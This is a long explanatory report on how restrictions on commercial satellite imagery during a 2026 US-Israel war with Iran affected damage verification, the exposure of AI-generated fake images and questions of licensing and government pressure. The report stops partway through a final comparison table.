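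Video showed things that no satellite could, including the missile at Minab and damage to the side of a tower block. It could also appear within minutes if someone filmed the strike and managed to get the clip out. According to GIJN, Merlyn Thomas of BBC Verify said timely satellite images were essential for checking such footage. Investigators might need only an old map to check a video filmed near a landmark, but they might not be able to confirm one that showed smoke behind a featureless wall until a satellite photographed the damage.

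| Source | Cost | Detail | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Low hundreds of dollars an image | 0.3 m at best | Depends on orders and weather |
| Sentinel-2 photographs | Free | 10 m at best | Every few days under clear skies |
| Sentinel-1 radar | Free | 10 m, or about 40 m for coherence | New data once or twice a week; a reliable result takes longer |
| Weather satellites | Free to view | Hundreds of metres to kilometres | Minutes to hours |
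| Video from the ground | Usually free | Can show the weapon itself | Minutes to weeks |

### What the restored images added

In July, Planet restored access to 250,000 images, which gave reporters a chance to check months of estimates against better pictures. The images covered almost 800 places in Iran, but restrictions still applied to most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to a summary of the BBC's report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Reporters could therefore re-examine damage in Iran, but probably not at most of the American bases in the *Post*'s count.

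Israel National News wrote that the images revealed "destruction across nearly 800 military sites", but Ukrinform's version, in which 800 is the number of places photographed, is much more likely to be right. The BBC concentrated on two areas, Isfahan and Bushehr, so it had no basis for a national count of damaged sites. The intelligence company Janes also puts the total number of military and Revolutionary Guard bases in Iran at 197, about a quarter of 800, though "sites" could include smaller installations.

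Around Bushehr, a city on the Gulf coast, the BBC and Janes found damaged hangars, ammunition stores, shipyards, piers and missile launch sites, as well as destroyed aircraft and sunken ships. Iran had already repaired some of the craters in the runways. In some areas marked as military on public maps, almost every building was gone. At Isfahan, they found damage to buildings that Janes identified as an air base's ammunition store. More than 60 structures were badly damaged or destroyed at a base south of the city, and about a dozen at another near Baharestan.

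Israel National News places the 60 damaged structures at the air base instead. Ukrinform's account is probably more reliable because it describes each of three sites separately.

Verified videos had already shown that American and Israeli forces had attacked these places, according to Ukrinform. Images from early March showed damage at Natanz, the uranium enrichment site in Isfahan province, according to Al Jazeera's *Satellite images show destruction of the US-Israel war on Iran*. The restored images added detail on the extent of the damage and the kinds of building affected. Jeremy Binnie of Janes told the BBC that the damage was consistent with American and Israeli reports of a campaign against both Iran's forces and "the infrastructure behind them".

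The images broadly support the radar maps but do not properly test them. Bellingcat had highlighted a damaged garrison in Isfahan in April, and EAMENA's weak signals from the historic centre fit a campaign aimed at bases outside it. But neither account of the BBC's work mentions a comparison with radar. A proper test would use the sharp images to label every building in part of Isfahan as damaged or intact, then count the radar map's hits, misses and false alarms. The BBC's lists of damaged bases cannot be used to count false alarms, because they leave out intact buildings that radar may have flagged.

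### Which claims could still be checked

Investigators could still check claims of heavy damage at known sites throughout. In June, before the restoration, BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* identified 51 damaged sites in Iran, using older Planet images and foreign suppliers. That is about a quarter of the 197 bases that Janes estimated, and the BBC said its count was probably incomplete.

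Investigators could also track repairs with only occasional images, because repairs take weeks. The BBC found that Iran had excavated damaged tunnels at its Tabriz missile base during the ceasefire. In July CNN found repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at the nuclear sites of Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

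Dates became harder to establish. The BBC dated the strikes that destroyed at least 17 aircraft at Mehrabad airport in Tehran to 7 March, when Planet was still releasing images of Iran. For at least 13 aircraft hit at Shiraz, it could only give a range from 2 to 17 April, probably the dates of the last image before the attack and the first one after it. The destruction was equally clear at both airfields, but checking a claim about the day of the Shiraz strike would have required other evidence.

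Investigators could also still make detailed counts of damage at American bases, though they often relied on Iran's pictures and continued to do so after Planet reopened its Iranian archive. After the July attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, the *New York Times* again cited Iranian satellite images, which showed damage to at least 20 structures, according to The Jerusalem Post. If Iran had stopped publishing images, Sentinel-2 could still have shown the largest burnt buildings, but not in enough detail for a count like the *Post*'s.

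Investigators could mostly no longer verify claims about things that move. They could not use free images to confirm that a convoy had left a base or that a launcher had stood in a particular field. To do that, a newsroom would have needed to buy a sharp image taken at the right hour. Outsiders also could not check Hegseth's announcement on 13 March that American and Israeli strikes had hit more than 15,000 targets. Many targets may have been vehicles or separate points within one building, so even a perfect count of damaged buildings would not have verified the number.

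The other main loss was the ability to find small strikes that nobody had filmed or reported. Radar was likely to miss them, and no one would have known to order a photograph. In July, investigators could begin looking for these strikes in Iran, wherever the restored archive covered the right place, but they still could not do so in Lebanon and Gaza.

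## Whether the missing images left room for AI fakes

In March 2026, several publications linked Planet's delays to the spread of fake satellite images, which in this war were usually generated or altered with AI. According to Hvylya, *The Economist* argued that because real images were delayed or blocked, people had no ready images to check fakes against, so propagandists could publish them with "little fear of instant debunking". DW's *Fact check* (2026) described "a vacuum" of information that fabricated images were increasingly filling. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* made the same connection.

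Most of the well-known fakes appeared before the delays began, and investigators did not need recent images to expose them. Both facts count against the argument that the missing images left room for fakes.

### The *Tehran Times* radar image

On 28 February, the first day of the war, the Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X as "before" and "after" views of the site, and wrote that the radar had been "completely destroyed today". DW reports that the post had more than 950,000 views. The AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) says the image drew millions of views as it spread in several languages. *The Economist* cited the image as an example of what the missing images had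 made possible.

Both pictures are of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet base in Manama, Bahrain, not Qatar. The "before" image is a Google Earth picture from February 2025, and someone used AI to add damage to it to make the "after" image. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, noticed that "all the cars stayed in the exact same location" (Lahiri, 2026, *Iran’s state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*, Euronews).

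Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, laid one picture over the other and found that the "after" image had extra structures on a roof and differently shaped solar panels, although the cars were identical. Identical cars alone could mean that a satellite took the two pictures a few minutes apart, but new structures would have taken weeks or months to build, and the cars would have moved in that time. An explosion could not have added the structures either. The Australian news agency AAP found the same extra buildings. It also ran the image through Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark in images made with the company's AI tools, and the detector showed that Google AI had generated "all or part" of it (Summers, 2026, *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*).

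The posting date matters because Planet only began delaying images on 6 March. Lahiri and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* both date the newspaper's post to 28 February. The database entry is weak evidence by itself, because the only report it lists, Chopra's, does not date the post. BBC Verify says the fake began to spread the day after the first strikes, which would be 1 March.

The best evidence is in Schenk's article, which includes a screenshot of what appears to be the same pair of images on Facebook, taken at 21:49 UTC on 28 February. It was then 1:19 a.m. on 1 March in Tehran, so time zones may explain the disagreement over the date. On either date, the fake was circulating at least five days before Planet's first delay and more than a week before the two-week delay that *The Economist* blamed.

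Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and BBC Verify confirmed several videos of drone and missile strikes there on the first day. By 3 March, Summers could point to genuine satellite images from Reuters and the *New York Times* that showed damage to the base, including the white dome visible in the fake. The real damage differed in detail from the invented damage. The fake also had the wrong country and probably the wrong kind of equipment, since The Space Review lists satellite communications terminals among the losses there, but the base it showed had been damaged. Readers could compare the fake with genuine images within days because satellite companies were still releasing them normally.

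On 3 March, an account on X posted another picture, supposedly of the destroyed Qatari radar. It showed a single eight-sided antenna. Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, also for Lead Stories, used Google Maps and a drawing published in 2017 to establish that the real radar has three circular antennas on a large rectangular building. She noted, however, that no updated satellite image had confirmed the Revolutionary Guard's announcement, and neither had American or Qatari officials. Old images were enough to show that the picture was fake, but finding out whether the radar was still standing would have required a new one.

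### The painted aircraft

Another fake purported to show an Iranian airfield from above, with silhouettes of fighter jets painted on the ground and a bomb crater where one of them had been. It implied that the Americans had wasted a bomb on a painted jet.

The claim that the US had struck painted decoys was circulating days before a satellite-style image of the strike appeared. On 1 March, US Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes parked on a tarmac. Within hours, fake accounts were circulating videos that claimed the planes were painted decoys, according to *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for tracking online disinformation. The satellite-style image appeared on Telegram on 5 March, according to Manojlović (2026) in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, and a Facebook page posted it the next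 day. The Facebook post drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, as Islam found for the fact-checking group Dismislab in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*.

Hagin noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. AFP's fact-checkers noted that the silhouettes were identical and too large for the nearby buildings, and that neat circles surrounded the crater. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark with high confidence and marked the entire image as AI-generated.

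A fresh satellite image could not have helped with any of this, because without a real location there was no airfield to photograph for comparison. Planet also wasn't withholding new images of Iran when the picture appeared, because its first notice on 6 March did not cover Iran.

Recent images would have been more useful for testing the Facebook caption, which said Iran had used the same trick at more than a hundred airbases. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no statement from Iranian officials supporting this, but Iran has used decoys before, so the idea was not absurd. An investigator could have tested it with sharp, recent images of several airfields, but such images became much harder to get after 9 March.

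### The Qatar oil fires and the false MizarVision account

On 19 March, ten days into the 14-day delay, an X user posted a satellite-style image of the Persian Gulf with black smoke rising from Qatar and wrote that the country's large oil fields were on fire. The post received more than 349,000 views within days, according to MEAWW's *Fact Check* (2026). Iran had attacked Qatar's liquefied natural gas facilities, which made the image more plausible.

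This fake fits *The Economist*'s argument in its timing, but it was also the easiest to expose. It had the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the lower-right corner. One user enlarged the logo and replied, "You are not even trying anymore." DW added that the smoke did not look like real smoke seen from orbit at that scale. Anyone could also have compared the fake with a free weather satellite image, where a fire large enough to be visible in a view of the whole Gulf should have appeared too.

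The delay made it harder to find a sharp image of the real damage. If Planet photographed the gas facilities on 19 March, the image was not due in its archive until 2 April, four days after DW published its fact check. DW could tell readers that the picture it had checked was false, but they could not look up a current Planet image of the damage.

DW also investigated an X account that used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, the Chinese company whose genuine images had shown American bases before the war. The impostor posted a black-and-white "satellite" view of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery with several plumes of smoke. All the explosions were at almost the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times. The layout of the tanks matched a real image on Google Earth. DW says the picture had appeared many times online but does not give a view count.

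Accounts like this borrow the credibility of researchers who do open-source verification. Hagin told Chopra that such research had become a way around censorship in countries like Iran, and that "disinformation agents" were now preying on it. But the delays cannot explain why someone set up the false MizarVision account, because it dates from January and the real company warned about impostors in February.

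| Image | First known date | Planet's delay for that area | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before and after" of a radar | 28 February | None | Google Earth match, identical cars, extra buildings, SynthID |
| Other picture of the Qatari radar | 3 March | None | Google Maps |
| Painted aircraft | 5 March | None | Nonsense coordinates, identical jets, SynthID |
| Qatar oil fires | 19 March | 14 days | Gemini logo, unrealistic smoke |
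| Ras Laffan refinery | By 29 March | Depends on the exact date | Copied smoke, Google Earth match |

Fact-checkers exposed all five fakes without a new satellite image. This is partly a selection effect, because they tend to publish the cases they can settle. A fake that could be exposed only with a recent image might never have appeared in a fact check if nobody had one.

### How the checks work and when they fail

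Archive matching means finding the real picture that a forger started from. An investigator identifies the place, opens older images of it and looks for details that should have changed but have not, such as cars and shadows. Planet's delays did not prevent this, because Google Earth remained public and Planet's pre-war images stayed in its archive. Checking older images also works on a picture of an invented place if the forger claims it shows a real one. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* rejected a picture of Ali Al Salem Air Base because genuine satellite images showed a far larger base and nothing that matched the picture.

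A related method, reverse image search, finds earlier copies of a picture online. It is most useful against real images with false dates. On 8 March, an X user posted a satellite picture of burning oil wells without comment, as if it were current. Sarah Thompson found that it showed Kuwait in April 1991.

Archive matching is much weaker against a fake that hides damage. Suppose a forger takes a real image of a bombed airfield and uses AI to remove the craters. The buildings will match the pre-war archive and the cars will differ from it, as in a genuine new picture of an undamaged base. To detect the fake, an investigator would need a second image taken after the strike. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that Iran erased damage in this way from images of its air bases and of oil facilities near Abadan, but it identifies no specific image and gives no source for the claim. The argument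 that missing images left room for fakes is strongest for this kind, though there is little public evidence that anyone used one in the war.

Fresh images can also help when a fake adds damage to a place that really was attacked. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey in Niger, pictures online purported to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor told Chopra that its satellite images had helped confirm that the pictures were fake. If a similar picture of a Gulf airport had appeared after an Iranian attack in late March, investigators relying on Planet would have had to wait two weeks for the same kind of evidence.

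A watermark can expose an AI fake in seconds, but only if the image has one. SynthID covers Google's tools, so a forger can avoid it by using another company's. Full Fact points out that a missing SynthID mark does not prove that an image is real. People can also crop out a visible logo like the one on the Qatar image. When a SynthID mark is present, it shows that a Google tool generated or edited the image, but not necessarily what the tool changed. A genuine photograph that someone only sharpened with such a tool could also carry a watermark.

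AI detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave, and usually report the probability that an image is AI-generated. Their scores varied widely in this war. Hive gave the painted aircraft 99.8%, while ImageWhisperer gave the Qatar oil fires only 73%, although that picture had an AI company's logo in the corner. DW warned that such tools also flag real images.

As with the radar maps of damage, false alarms add up when most of the images are real. If 50 images in 1,000 are fakes, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real images, about two-thirds of the images it flags will be real.

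Detection software has particular trouble with satellite images because many detectors were developed for faces and rely on clues that are absent from a view of the ground. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), which tests detection software on about 134,000 real and AI-generated satellite images, reports that forgeries tend to have subtler flaws spread over a large area, such as repeated terrain or inconsistent shadows. A fake like the *Tehran Times* image is also difficult to detect because most of it is a genuine photograph. Two collections of test images, *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) and *GDD* (2026), therefore cover the harder task of finding which part of an image someone has altered.

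People are not very good at spotting AI images either. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort real photographs from AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved little with practice. The images were deliberately difficult, and people spent an average of seven seconds on each, so careful readers might do better.

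Training may help people tell real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts got better at this after a 30-minute course. The paper cites an earlier study in which people who had learned to catch more fakes also rejected more real pictures.

Both experiments used general images, and the evidence on satellite images is mainly expert opinion. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that most people have "very limited familiarity" with satellite images and would probably miss a small change. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, said that people assume satellite images are hard to fake because they are hard to take. Both explanations are plausible and would apply whether or not Planet was delaying its images.

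### What the counts measured

The most widely quoted figure comes from Stuart A. Thompson's (2026) *New York Times* article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, which reported more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war from the previous two weeks. The newspaper counted each fake once, however often people had shared it. The article appeared on 13 March, so Planet was still releasing images normally for about the first half of that period.

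The total also includes fakes of all kinds, such as videos of explosions, ruined streets and protesting soldiers. A recent satellite image would not help expose many of these. The Decoder mentioned the figure alongside Planet's 14-day delay, but the count has no earlier period for comparison and does not show that the delay led to any additional fakes.

Cyabra's first study, *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), has the same timing problem. It covers X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March. Planet announced its first delay on 6 March and normally took up to a day to publish an image, so hardly any images were missing in that period.

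Cyabra found more than 37,000 posts promoting pro-Iranian narratives, with over 145 million views, and judged 19% of the accounts involved to be fake. The view count does not measure the audience for fake satellite images, since TikTok supplied 72% of the views and the report's examples are mostly videos. Posts from fake accounts generated only about 18 million potential views. The report also describes the 37,000 posts as AI-generated or manipulated in one place and as promoting Iran's narrative in another. The second description could include genuine videos and ordinary opinions.

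Cyabra's second investigation ran to 23 March, covering most of the first two weeks of the longer delay. It examined 47 fake accounts with more than 40 million views. Their videos showed American military funerals, soldiers in distress and grieving children, scenes that satellite images could hardly have disproved. But Cyabra chose the accounts because they spread anti-American stories, so its findings cannot show whether fake satellite images became more or less common in those weeks.

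Only one report of an increase is specifically about fake satellite images during the war. Amir Farhand, founder of the Australian mapping platform Soar, told Murphy in April that his company had tracked "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery during this conflict". Farhand's platform works with satellite images every day, so he was well placed to notice. But Murphy's article has no figures or starting date for the spike, and "during this conflict" covers a week of normal service as well as a month of delays. Africk also told Chopra he had seen an increase, but connected it with major news events in general.

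Other evidence suggests that much of the increase came before the delays. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that early on 4 March, BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh wrote that the war might already have broken the record for the number of AI-generated images and videos to go viral in a conflict. By 6 March, Lahiri reports, the news-rating company NewsGuard had identified 18 false war claims from Iranian sources since the fighting began, compared with five in the two weeks before the war. The war itself is the obvious explanation for that rise.

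### The war of June 2025

AI fakes also spread quickly during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when there was no known delay of this kind in releasing satellite images. At the time, Emmanuelle Saliba of the digital forensics company GetReal told BBC Verify that generative AI had not been used so widely in any earlier conflict, PolitiFact reported.

Then, too, the *Tehran Times* posted a video of Tel Aviv in ruins that had come from a TikTok account specialising in AI-generated destruction, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*. Factnameh, a Canadian-based group that checks Iranian news, also found AI images of Israeli F-35 fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. For weeks, Iranian officials and state media repeated the claim of the shootdowns.

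Factnameh's account of the first day suggests that AI fakes don't depend only on a shortage of real images. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June, the group expected people to post old pictures as new ones, as they had in earlier crises when information was scarce. It found none, because residents were posting so many genuine images. AI fakes, including invented scenes of Tel Aviv, still flooded social media soon after Iran retaliated.

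NewsGuard counted false claims at similar rates in the 2025 and 2026 wars. *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) listed 26 by 26 June, or about two a day. NewsGuard found 18 in the first week of the 2026 war, or nearly three a day. The difference is too small to mean much, because the figures depend on how many analysts were looking and what they counted.

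Even a large difference would be hard to attribute to Planet's delays, because the 2026 war involved more countries and AI tools had improved since the earlier war. Brookings points to other causes present in both wars. People want reliable information faster than anyone can supply it, and X pays users based on their posts' views. X and Meta had also come to rely more on their users to moderate content.

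### More fakes, longer-lived fakes and doubted real images

The claim that missing images caused people to make more fakes has the least support. Most of the prominent fakes came before the delays, and forgers had other reasons to make them. The delays may still have encouraged some fakes later in the spring.

Researchers could test this using Planet's changes in July, when it restored images of Iran while restrictions still applied to Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. They could collect fake satellite images of each place using the same search method and divide the number of fakes by the number of reported strikes. If missing images encourage fakes, the rate for Iran should have fallen after early July compared with the rate for Lebanon. The *Times* and Cyabra counts cannot be used for this test because both end in March, and Farhand gives no numbers for the spike.

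The second possibility is that people believed fakes for longer. *The Economist*'s main example, the *Tehran Times* pair, is again evidence against this. Lead Stories exposed it on 28 February, the day it appeared, and at least three other organisations had done so by 3 March. The image still reached a huge audience. AFP had exposed the painted aircraft by 9 March, but a Bosnian fact-check appeared only on 26 March, three weeks after the picture reached Telegram. Satellite access cannot explain that lag, because the Bosnian article relied on AI detectors and visual clues that were available from the start.

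View counts don't show how many people believed an image, and some people who shared the Qatar picture may have been mocking it. The delays could still have affected belief indirectly. In the first week of the war, fact-checkers could show readers the fake next to a real picture of the same base. Later in March, they could often say only that the picture was false, which left the fake as the most vivid image of the attack.

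Researchers could test whether this matters by showing two groups the same fake and correction, and also showing one group a genuine image of the site. A week later, they could ask both groups what had happened there.

The evidence that people doubted real images is stronger, and fresh satellite pictures mattered much more in these cases. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iranian media published an aerial photograph of rows of graves at a mass funeral. Opponents of the government said AI had generated it. Kansara and Negahdari describe in *What Iranians are being told about the war* how the BBC matched the trees, roads and a nearby building to a cemetery 3.7 kilometres from the school. Satellite images showed bare ground there the day before the funeral and freshly dug graves the day after.

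Old images could confirm the location, but they could not show that anyone had dug the graves that week. Checkers can expose a fake by finding a single impossible detail, but to confirm a real photograph of a new event they often need independent evidence from about the same time. The delays removed much of that evidence but left checkers mostly able to look for impossible details.

By 13 November, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) had identified 169 false claims about the war for NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*. They found that these increasingly included assertions that authentic images or videos were AI-generated. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also misidentified a genuine picture of the destroyed school. For hours, it told users who asked about the picture that it was old, according to EBU.

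Exposed fakes probably make such accusations more persuasive. A reader who knew that the *Tehran Times* had published one false satellite image had some reason to distrust the next picture from Iran. Yet the *Washington Post* had found no sign of manipulation in the Iranian satellite images it checked.

None of this shows that Planet's delays increased the number of false accusations. Factnameh had seen people dismiss genuine photographs and videos as fake in June 2025, and the disputes over the Minab pictures began before the first delay. To measure the effect, researchers would need a list of real images that people had wrongly called fake before and after 9 March, with the time it took to show that each was real. The BBC could use a satellite image from the day after the Minab funeral. An investigator without special access who was checking a funeral in Iran in mid-April would have had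 to wait until July for Planet's picture of the graves, or find another company that had photographed the cemetery.

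## Who decided, and why

Planet described its restrictions differently in March and April. In March a spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the 14-day delay was Planet's own decision and did not come from "a directive or requirement from any government", The Spokesman-Review reports. On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had "requested all satellite imagery providers voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", according to the text Planet gave Columbia Journalism Review.

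The two statements are compatible. In March Planet denied only that a government had ordered the delay. It also told customers that it had consulted experts "inside and outside of government", who may well have recommended one. In July Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reported that Planet had also ruled out a government request or pressure, but the words quoted in the *Post* do not rule out either. By April Planet was openly acting on a request, though it still called its compliance voluntary.

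The published text of Planet's email does not identify the official or agency that made the request. Columbia Journalism Review contacted eight government offices, including the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys commercial images for the intelligence agencies. Three did not reply and five declined to comment. The evidence for the request is therefore Planet's own account, which is probably true because Planet would have taken a large risk by inventing a request from the government that licenses its satellites.

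Vantor's denial that the government had contacted it is harder to reconcile with Planet's claim that the request went to "all" providers. Vantor told Columbia Journalism Review, more narrowly, that it had received no explicit requests. Officials may have seen little need to ask, since Vantor was already limiting access to parts of the region and never gave newsrooms images of American forces. If so, Planet was wrong about "all" providers, perhaps because an official had described the request to it that way. Vantor's word "explicit" also leaves open the possibility that officials hinted at what they wanted. No other company has publicly confirmed receiving the request.

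### What the licence allows

The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. In the United States, the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gives the Secretary of Commerce this job for private imaging satellites, according to *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019) from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA, which is part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences.

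A licence can include shutter control, which lets the government order a company to limit the images it takes or releases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the government could restrict certain images to itself and to recipients it approved. NOAA (2020) replaced those rules with looser ones. It reasoned that national security would benefit in the long run if American companies led the market. It also wanted the United States to be the "flag of choice" for satellite operators, who have a reason to set up elsewhere if they expect the government to restrict their images.

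The current rules, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), use the term "limited-operations directive" for a shutter-control order. Whether a company must obey one depends on who else sells comparable images.

| Licence tier | Who else sells comparable images | Can the government issue a directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Companies or other bodies without a US licence, such as foreign firms | No |
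| Tier 2 | Only other US licensees | Yes |
| Tier 3 | Nobody | Yes |

Neither Planet nor Vantor mentioned its tier in its published statements about the war. Airbus sells images at least as sharp as those from Planet's SkySats, which suggests that the SkySats could be in Tier 1. The same may not be true of the Doves, because officials also compare how often satellites take images, and Columbia Journalism Review describes the Doves' near-daily coverage as unparalleled among commercial satellites. The near-daily coverage that made newsrooms rely on Planet may therefore also expose it to shutter control.

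If the satellites are in Tier 1, the government had no power under these rules to order Planet to withhold anything. It also could not have added such a power in April, because the rules allow new conditions on an existing licence only when the company asks for a change or the government is enforcing the rules. Officials would have had to ask Planet to withhold images or pay it to do so.

Every licence contains two conditions that affect access to images. American companies may not release images of Israel that are sharper than a limit the Commerce Department sets based on what is commercially available. This restricts detail, not timing, so it does not explain why Planet withheld images of Israel. Companies must also offer images of a country's territory to its government on request, "without delay and on reasonable terms", unless the law or the licence forbids it. Scientific American's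 *War is getting harder to hide from space* is therefore nearly right that satellite companies have no obligation to release images promptly. The exception covers requests such as Kuwait's government asking for images of Kuwait, but not requests from newspapers.

### What a formal order would have required

If Hegseth had wanted a directive in April, and Planet's licence allowed one, he would have had to make the decision himself, because the rules do not let a Secretary of Defense delegate it. He would first have consulted the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Unless the matter was too urgent, the Commerce Secretary would also have had a chance to discuss the terms with him in person.

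Hegseth would then have sent the Commerce Secretary a determination describing the national security interest at risk, with copies to two of the president's advisers. The Commerce Department would have notified the companies immediately. The restrictions would have taken effect even if the Commerce Secretary thought them inappropriate, but the dispute could have gone to the president. The rules set a target of seven working days for an answer.

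They also say restrictions should cover "the smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary". Officials must consider milder measures than a ban, such as delaying images or reducing their quality. Planet's 14-day delay was one such measure, and the government would have had to consider whether it was enough before ordering a complete halt.

These limits come from a 2017 agreement between government departments, which the 2020 rules reproduce as an appendix. Under the agreement, restrictions "should" be limited, although Columbia Journalism Review describes this as an assurance in the 2020 update that they "must" be. The agreement creates no legal rights, so a company could not sue merely because a restricted area was too large. It also could not appeal to the Commerce Department to the extent that the case involved military or foreign affairs functions.

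Even so, a directive would have forced officials to justify withholding images of most of the Middle East for the rest of the war. They could have argued that the fighting covered a wide area and that the restriction would end with the war. They would have had more trouble explaining how three-week-old images of Gaza endangered anyone.

Because the government made a request instead of issuing a directive, no Cabinet member had to take responsibility and nobody had to describe the interest at risk. Officials could also approach every company, whatever its tier. But the request had no legal force, so Planet could legally refuse, set its own exceptions or stop complying at any time. Under a directive, the government can inspect a company's systems and penalise it for disobeying, but it could not use either power to enforce a request.

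### Why the First Amendment offers little help

American courts are more hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, than to any other form of censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

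Those newspapers already had the documents, whereas a newspaper that wants an image of Kuwait from Planet can't get one because Planet won't sell it. Nobody has forbidden the newspaper to print anything. A shutter-control order goes to the satellite company, which accepted the possibility of such orders when it took its licence. Columbia Journalism Review therefore considers these orders "largely insulated" from challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press.

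That protection is untested, because the government has never formally used shutter control. *Their Spy in the Sky*, an article in The Nation about the war in Afghanistan, predicted that an order would "surely end up in court", with news organisations among the challengers. A satellite company could argue that selling photographs is a form of speech, and a newspaper could argue that it has a right to receive them.

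A voluntary request is even harder to challenge, because a newspaper would first have to show that officials had coerced Planet. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress views the officials dislike. Planet has called its decisions voluntary, which would weaken a coercion claim. Planet probably has the best evidence of what officials told it, but it would have to oppose its own regulator to use it.

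### Earlier restrictions

The government has avoided formal orders before. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought all the available imaging time over the country on the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution. The Nation reports that an agency spokesman told a trade newsletter that censorship was "an additional benefit" rather than the main purpose. The defence analyst John Pike complained that the deal imposed shutter control without giving him or the news media "a legal basis for suing". The agency renewed the deal in November.

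That method would cost far more now, because the government would have to buy out several companies with hundreds of satellites between them, while a request costs nothing.

Columbia Journalism Review lists three more recent cases:

- After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar, now Vantor, limited or delayed images of the area.
- In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit images of its own territory that Russia might exploit.
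- In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid.

Ukraine's agreement most closely matches Planet's stated purpose, since a country under attack wanted to keep useful images from its enemy. The 2025 cut-off shows that governments also restrict images for reasons other than protecting troops. Unlike in Planet's case, the government was withholding images it had paid for.

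Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told the magazine that the 2026 limits were "business as usual" except that the public knew about them. He is right about the method, as companies and governments had used informal arrangements for 25 years, but the scale was new. The magazine calls the scope and duration unprecedented, and Murphy wrote that earlier delays over Gaza had never gone so far.

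### Troops, embarrassment and contracts

Planet says it acted to protect allied troops and civilians. Sam Lair accepts that reason for a two-week delay but told Columbia Journalism Review that the indefinite hold was "probably driven by embarrassing things that open-source information revealed." He mentioned images of dead schoolgirls and American service members. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, said he would like to believe the purpose was to protect troops, but that the administration's conduct had convinced him it was about "restricting our own view of what's going on."

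Neither man claimed inside knowledge. Lair called his view a guess, and Greer was reasoning from the administration's general record. Ollie Ballinger and Zach Toombs point to a possible motive in their *New York Times* piece, as Militarnyi summarises it. They say early images had revealed harm to civilian sites and unacknowledged damage to American bases. Officials therefore had a reason to want such images withheld, but nobody has produced a document or witness showing that they acted on it.

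Greer also explained why Planet agreed, telling Murphy that companies were complying because of "commercial incentive structures, not legal mandates". When a company's largest customer is also its regulator, he said, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin." Ballinger makes a similar point about the weight of a request from the largest customer. This explains why Planet agreed, but not why the government asked. Officials would have found a dependent company easier to persuade whether they wanted to protect troops or hide failures.

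Planet earns most of its revenue from defence and intelligence contracts. Their share was nearly 60% in the last quarter reported before April, according to The Public's Radio, and 74% in the results Planet announced in June. These figures include work for the German and Swedish militaries, so the American share is smaller. Planet's American customers include the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images for the military and spy agencies, and the US Navy, through a subsidiary.

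Satellite companies also had a recent reason to worry about losing government money. The White House had cut funds for the National Reconnaissance Office's purchases of commercial images, and in September 2025 the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore them, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). There is no public evidence that an official threatened Planet's contracts over its images of the war.

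The table compares the main facts with each explanation.

| Fact | Protecting troops | Avoiding embarrassment | Deference to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
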